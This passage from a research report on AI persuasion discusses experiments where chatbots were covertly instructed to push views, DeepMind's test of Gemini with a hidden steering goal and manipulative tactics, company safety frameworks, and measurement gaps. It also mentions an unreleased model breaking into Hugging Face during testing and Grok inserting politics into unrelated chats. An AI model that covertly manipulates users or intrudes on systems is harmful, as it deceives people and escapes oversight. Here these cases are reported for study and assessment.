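Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 standard deviations. For openings in the week before the survey, it was 0.09. These estimates compare people who behaved differently during the experiment, so they only suggest that the effect faded.

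The covert method could work when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the same chatbot, which they had instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted participants' views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The subject and comparison group differed from those in the main experiment, but the result makes it unlikely that badly written instructions explain the small main effect.

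Velez and colleagues also checked whether people's attitudes moved further when the chatbot had more chances to raise basic income. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often those chances would come up. The third of users with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes moved no further.

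This is weak evidence that extra exposures are useless. Even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. People who often discuss money and taxes with a chatbot may also have already thought more about basic income.

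The arguments also hurt the chatbot's reputation slightly. People in the covert group rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were earning money by using it. If a company made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, it would probably persuade more people, and more people would notice the attempt to persuade them.

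The experiment could overstate or understate the effects of ordinary use. It covered one issue, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarizing issues or in a prominent election. Payments and the added economic topics probably produced more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than just instruct it. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have made them more careful. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the first effect was small, so they don't know how long either effect lasted.

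### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues counted how often users did so on their platform. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude in the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections.

| Subject | Chatbot | Share of conversations |
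|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | Claude | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | Claude | 0.51% |
| Request for a voting recommendation | Claude | 0.01% |
| The 2026 midterms | Experimental chatbot | 0.74% |
| The war in Iran | Experimental chatbot | 0.7% |
| Immigration | Experimental chatbot | 0.3% |
| Abortion | Experimental chatbot | 0.04% |
| Economic problems | Experimental chatbot | 1.8% |
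| Everyday money and work | Experimental chatbot | 4.5% |

A company that relied on natural openings to change opinions on abortion would find one in about every 2,500 conversations. Openings were much easier to find for basic income.

A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can still reach many people. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week with Claude for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51 percent chance of being about elections. The chance of at least one such conversation is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34 percent. The real proportion of users who have one is probably lower, because some people talk about politics often and others never do. The openings for basic income also went repeatedly to the same people. Those who often talk about politics are also likely to be the politically engaged people whose views are hardest to change.

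Requests for a voting recommendation are rarer still. Of 10 million conversations, about 51,000 would discuss elections, and in about 1,000 the user would ask how to vote. But a person who asks how to vote has chosen to receive the message and may be undecided, so these conversations could matter more than you would expect from their number. None of these studies measured how much such users change their minds.

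### Campaigns that text first

Campaigns can also use AI to start conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had his campaign text voters with AI chatbots. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and called the decision to use them probably the most complicated of the campaign. Such chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day.

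Many of the messages also collect information. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes chatbots that learn what each voter wants and pass this on to shape the campaign's later messages. People in the political texting industry disagree about whether this will change much. Some expect a revolution, while others think voters find political texts annoying and that AI won't fix that.

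The reply rates support the sceptics, because three different ways of inviting people to talk each got a response from only one or two people in a hundred. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that in one campaign covered by CBS, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That makes two or three long conversations per thousand voters. In Wisconsin, about 0.9 percent of the people who got a text responded, and on Meta 0.9 percent of those who saw the $1 offer wrote at least twice.

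Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7 percent reply. If talking to the chatbot changes the minds of 5 percent of those who reply, as in the tuition experiment after five weeks, the campaign gains 850 supporters. A newer model might double that. Using personal information would increase the gain by about 5 percent if it helped as much as it did in the UK experiments. Raising the reply rate from 1.7 to 1.8 percent would increase it slightly more.

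Those 850 would be worth having if texting is cheap, and the first text may still affect voters who don't reply. Nobody has published an experiment that randomly assigned voters to receive these texts and measured how the whole group changed, including those who ignored them.

### Is attention the scarce input?

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who has long argued that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated, thinks attention will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

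The evidence supports the point about attention better than the point about existing views. Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against people's own position changed their views a lot, although basic income is an easy subject on which to change minds. Simon also cites experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between leading candidates by more than video advertisements usually do. Those participants had been recruited to talk to the AI, so these experiments also didn't test whether AI can get people's attention.

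Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI is better at persuasion than the best humans and any campaign can use it, the results should be visible outside experiments, and Tadepalli finds none. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns it described scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads.

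The midterm spending is poor evidence about chatbots because an AI-generated advertisement is still an advertisement, and using AI to make it may save money without making it more persuasive. The polls don't help much either. If AI had persuaded voters in September, October polls would already have reflected the change, so only persuasion in the last few days would have made Republicans beat their polls. Polls also miss by several points for other reasons, which could easily hide a one-point effect. The known foreign campaigns are only those that somebody caught, a problem that also affects Graphika's findings.

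There is still good evidence against very large effects, since a technology that moved most voters by 10 points would be hard to overlook. Tadepalli's explanation for the gap between experiments and elections is also convincing. People in experiments have volunteered their attention, and the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs for readers who trust it by default, whereas a canvasser or a campaign text gets a few seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise wrote of their UK experiments that it was unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

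Others have reached similar conclusions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks AI's advantage over professionals in the lab probably doesn't carry over to the real world, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

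Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues point out about their own result. Suppose a state has 5 million voters, a million of them use one company's chatbot regularly, and covert arguments win over 1 percent of those users. That is 10,000 votes, more than enough to change the closest results. But the estimate of 1 percentage point is compatible with no effect, and it comes from a topic on which people's views are easy to change. The company would also have to get through an election season without any of its million users, its employees or outside testers exposing it.

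Another, more serious reply is that more people will use chatbots for more things, which would raise the number of people reached, now the main limit on persuasion. Reply rates of 1 or 2 percent leave room for a fiftyfold increase. The effect per exposure can't grow nearly as much, since even the most persuasive combination of methods in the UK experiments moved people by 16 points, less than twice the average. If voters came to ask chatbots about candidates as routinely as they now search the web, campaigns and AI companies could reach them without interrupting them.

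Such a change would produce real conversations about politics, which matters because most users in the covert experiment saw the arguments but hardly changed their views. Campaigns lack opportunities to hold a voter's attention on one subject for several minutes. They can buy some of that attention for $2 or $3 a conversation, but so far only from the few people who agree to talk.

AI might also become better at attracting attention. Linch counts attracting attention and building relationships as forms of persuasion, but most experiments don't test them because researchers pay people to take part. Personalization might help more with attracting attention than with arguing, although it did not significantly raise engagement with the AI-written travel advertisements on Meta.

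## What assessments measure and what each measure misses

Before releasing a model, a company can pay people to argue with it, but it can't observe how often the public will do so. That is one reason formal assessments of AI persuasion have focused on the effect per exposure, even though a lack of exposures seems to limit persuasion more.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated a model by the most persuasive content the model could produce, assuming that such content would then cost almost nothing.

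| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article |
| Medium | Match a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and had to stop developing any model that was still rated critical.

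This scale combines effect per exposure with production cost and leaves out exposure. The two lower levels are easy to test, and current models are clearly past the medium one. In the contest with humans, AI without limits moved opinions by about 13 percentage points, and random members of the public moved them by 4.7. It is impossible to tell from the definition whether that makes a model "high", because a person who sways a whole country needs an audience and a reputation as well as good arguments.

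The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the persuasion category. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without addressing each one, and that many persuasion risks call for society-wide solutions. According to the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

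Persuasion arguably fails the "measurable" criterion, which requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. An experiment can show how much a conversation persuades people, but not how many such conversations will take place. Investigations of misuse may catch a propagandist, but they don't show how persuasive a model is or how often ordinary users encounter persuasion that breaks no rule.

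Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected expert reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said it ignored people at particular risk, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. One safety researcher, who asked for anonymity, defended OpenAI and considered terms of service a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, a risk the researcher saw as vaguer than help with a chemical attack and hard to evaluate before release.

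The most detailed objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of "research categories", the risks it did not yet track but wanted to understand better. Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that explained the exclusion, that harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Excluding a harm on that basis makes sense when people can repair it once they notice it, but people who have been persuaded may not want to, and may persuade others not to.

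This argument is strongest for a model that can convince almost anyone of anything, which is far beyond what experiments have found. Even the most persuasive combination of methods in the UK experiments moved people by 16 points on average, and persuasive effects have mostly faded within months. Still, Mowshowitz is right that a framework for future dangers should start measuring them early, because without regular tests a company couldn't tell whether its models were becoming more persuasive.

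OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced this in August 2026, after an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, appeared to be approaching OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The stated reasons concern hacking and monitoring, not persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since.

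### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition gives no number for "substantially". The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. It introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but none for manipulation.

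In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, Goldman and Kahn reported. Companies that choose to follow the final code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study behind its own test. This study is separate from the company's five-day study of personalized chatbots. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy in the public policy experiments, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund in the finance experiments, and chose between two fictional food supplements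 in the health experiments.

About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the rest. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

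| Domain | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened their view, switched sides or signed a petition. Donations did not differ significantly. | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened their choice, switched funds or invested their bonus. | More people strengthened their choice. Nothing else differed significantly. |
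| Health | More people switched supplements, but only when Gemini had instructions to manipulate. | More people switched |

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether counting manipulative tactics could predict how much a model changes minds. If it could, companies could test models with software instead of recruiting thousands of people. They had a language model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's views or behaviour.

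People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned a group. These are only correlations, and no tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. How often a model manipulates therefore doesn't measure how well it persuades. Manipulation may still work in some cases, because instructing Gemini to manipulate did help for some outcomes in finance and health, where the researchers did not count tactics.

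The count also omits inaccurate factual claims, which are not among the eight tactics even though Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation to include misrepresenting information. This omission is worrying because, in the earlier UK experiments, models that relied on facts and evidence were more persuasive and often less accurate. Such a model could make dozens of false claims about tram fares and still get a low manipulation score if it didn't frighten or shame anyone.

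The control group's cards were one-sided, so the results measure how much more Gemini persuaded people than a biased text did, not its full effect compared with no persuasion. Gemini's poor results in health may partly reflect unusually convincing cards, which presented their claims as reviews from a focus group. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

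*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's summary, describes the method as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution is more accurate, because the researchers tested one model in conversations they had arranged. They left out the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns, and named highly personalized manipulation as a subject for future work.

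### Comparing frontier models

A company's test of its own model can't show whether a competitor's is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore gave seven models the same task in two experiments with 19,145 people recruited on Prolific. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The researchers counted how many people ended up on the chatbot's side, so their results are not comparable to points on a 0 to 100 scale.

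In the August 2025 experiment, conversations with chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their earlier study, adjusted to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Only the immigration result comes from a direct randomized comparison, but it is clear without the minimum wage figures.

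The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models with two kinds of instructions. One simply asked the model to persuade, and the other was the information instruction from the UK experiments.

| Model | Basic instruction | Information instruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

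Chen and colleagues emphasise the combined ranking, with Claude first and Grok last, but the two middle columns matter more for assessing a model. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the basic instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction. The estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, so GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be chance. An assessor who had tried only the information instruction, which worked best in the UK, would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

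The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Naming sources and numbers had no significant association with attitude change, which fits poorly with the UK findings on information density. Urging people to act, such as by signing a petition, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

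Both experiments date from 2025, and newer models may rank differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 26.2 points when it argued for the liberal policy but only 11.8 when it argued against it, perhaps because different people heard each side. A test with one issue, one side and one instruction can't reliably measure a model's persuasiveness.

Assessments can separately measure whether a model agrees to persuade people. The chatbots in this comparison almost never refused. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful causes such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models refused nearly every time, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusing to argue for harmful causes offers little protection against campaigns on ordinary political issues such as the minimum wage.

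### Six quantities and how to measure them

All of these assessments concern conversations or messages that somebody receives. The table adds the other quantities that determine how much persuasion takes place.

| Quantity | Study design that measures it | Measurable before release? | Model or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per exposure | Randomly assign people to a persuasive message or conversation or to a control group, and ask again weeks later | Yes | Mostly the model, but also its instructions and any further training |
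| Personalization gain | Compare the same model with and without facts about the person, and with facts about somebody else | Yes, for the data and methods that testers have | Both: the model uses the data, the deployer supplies it |
| Targeting gain | Compare the best message for each group with the single best message, using new participants | Partly, for a given set of messages | Mostly deployment |
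| Production cost | Record the cost of each usable message, including the time people spend checking drafts | Mostly | Both: the model's price and quality, the user's wages and standards |
| Exposure in ordinary use | Count persuasive conversations in usage records, or randomize who gets a feature and survey everyone | No, except in a limited trial | Deployment |
| Coordinated activity | Look for linked accounts and shared content across platforms, and trace them to an operator | No, though testers can simulate a campaign | Deployment, usually across several companies |

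Most of what companies can measure well before release is a property of the model. Quantities that depend on deployment become measurable later. Targeting is a partial exception, because a campaign could test its messages before sending them. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which messages its customers will write or which voters they will target.

### The dispute over what to measure

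One argument for testing the effect per exposure is that it is the only one of these measures that has worked at scale before or shortly after a release. It also gives a company time to change the model. In the UK experiments, one update raised GPT-4o's effect by 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that companies should repeat the test after major updates. Google DeepMind uses general capability benchmarks to help decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, and these could miss a change like that.

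The best objection to the survey test is that it pays people for the attention that a real persuader has to win. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert arguments moved people about a tenth as far as one open conversation, so a model that scores high in a survey can still persuade people very little in daily use. A low score isn't reassuring either, because further training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Persuasiveness also isn't harmful in itself. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

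Velez and colleagues urge assessors to measure how often persuasion reaches users, which now seems to be the main limit on AI persuasion. A company could publish the share of users who have a political conversation each month and check a sample of those conversations for one-sided arguments. However, the figures arrive only after release, and the company owns the records and might have something to hide. The figures can also become outdated suddenly, as happened when Grok, which had previously left South African politics alone, began to bring it up in conversations about baseball.

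Measuring exposure again whenever the product changes would partly address this problem. OpenAI already treats a significant change in how people can use a model as a possible reason to reassess the risks it still tracks. A similar rule for persuasion would apply when a chatbot gains a news feed or starts messaging users first.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms and governments to monitor coordinated campaigns. A swarm of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular even if none of its posts is especially persuasive, and tests of single conversations can't detect this effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flooding social media might have effects similar to those of their conversations, on a much larger scale, but they did not test this.

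Investigators can count only the campaigns they find. AI companies see what their users ask for but not what happens to the text, and they can't see propagandists who run open models on their own computers. Social media platforms see the posts without knowing where they came from. Even a complete list of campaigns would not show whether they had persuaded anyone.

The case for more research on personalization is that present results may understate its effect. Most tests have used short profiles, and the average gain of 0.43 percentage points in the UK experiments could grow if models could draw on months of private conversations. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots that asked about people's situations and responded directly to their claims tended to persuade them more, though this too is only a correlation.

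No result could refute this argument, since a better method or richer data might always come later. The argument also conflates what a model could do with what a campaign will achieve, which may be less than 0.43 pp if the campaign has to guess people's traits. Researchers could make the question answerable by saying in advance how large a gain would worry them, then running a test large enough to detect that gain each time chatbots get access to a new kind of personal data.

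### Passing a test while the risk grows

Suppose a company lets political campaigns sponsor conversations in an assistant with 10 million users. Under its safety rule, it won't release a model that moves people by more than 10 percentage points in a survey experiment. It replaces its old model with a slightly less persuasive one and, in the same month, starts suggesting election questions on the assistant's home page.

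| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | 9 pp | 8 pp |
| Result of the safety test | Pass | Pass, by a wider margin |
| Users who have a sponsored conversation | 1% | 5% |
| Exposures | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Total shift (person-points) | 900,000 | 4,000,000 |

The total more than quadruples even though the test result improves. The new model's effect would have had to fall to 1.8 percentage points to keep the total at its old level. A count of manipulative tactics might also have improved, if the new model used more statistics and fewer appeals to fear.

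Google DeepMind's framework treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable to release, however widely it is used. The framework considers the scope of a release only once a model has reached a threshold, and a small private release can then count in the model's favour. The company says that it also monitors models after release and has other safety rules for less severe risks.

In the example, a monthly count of sponsored conversations would reveal the change only after half a million people had taken part. A trial of the new home page with 1 percent of users, or 100,000 people, could have predicted it. If 5,000 of them had a sponsored conversation, instead of the usual 1,000, the company would know before the full launch that exposure was about to rise fivefold.
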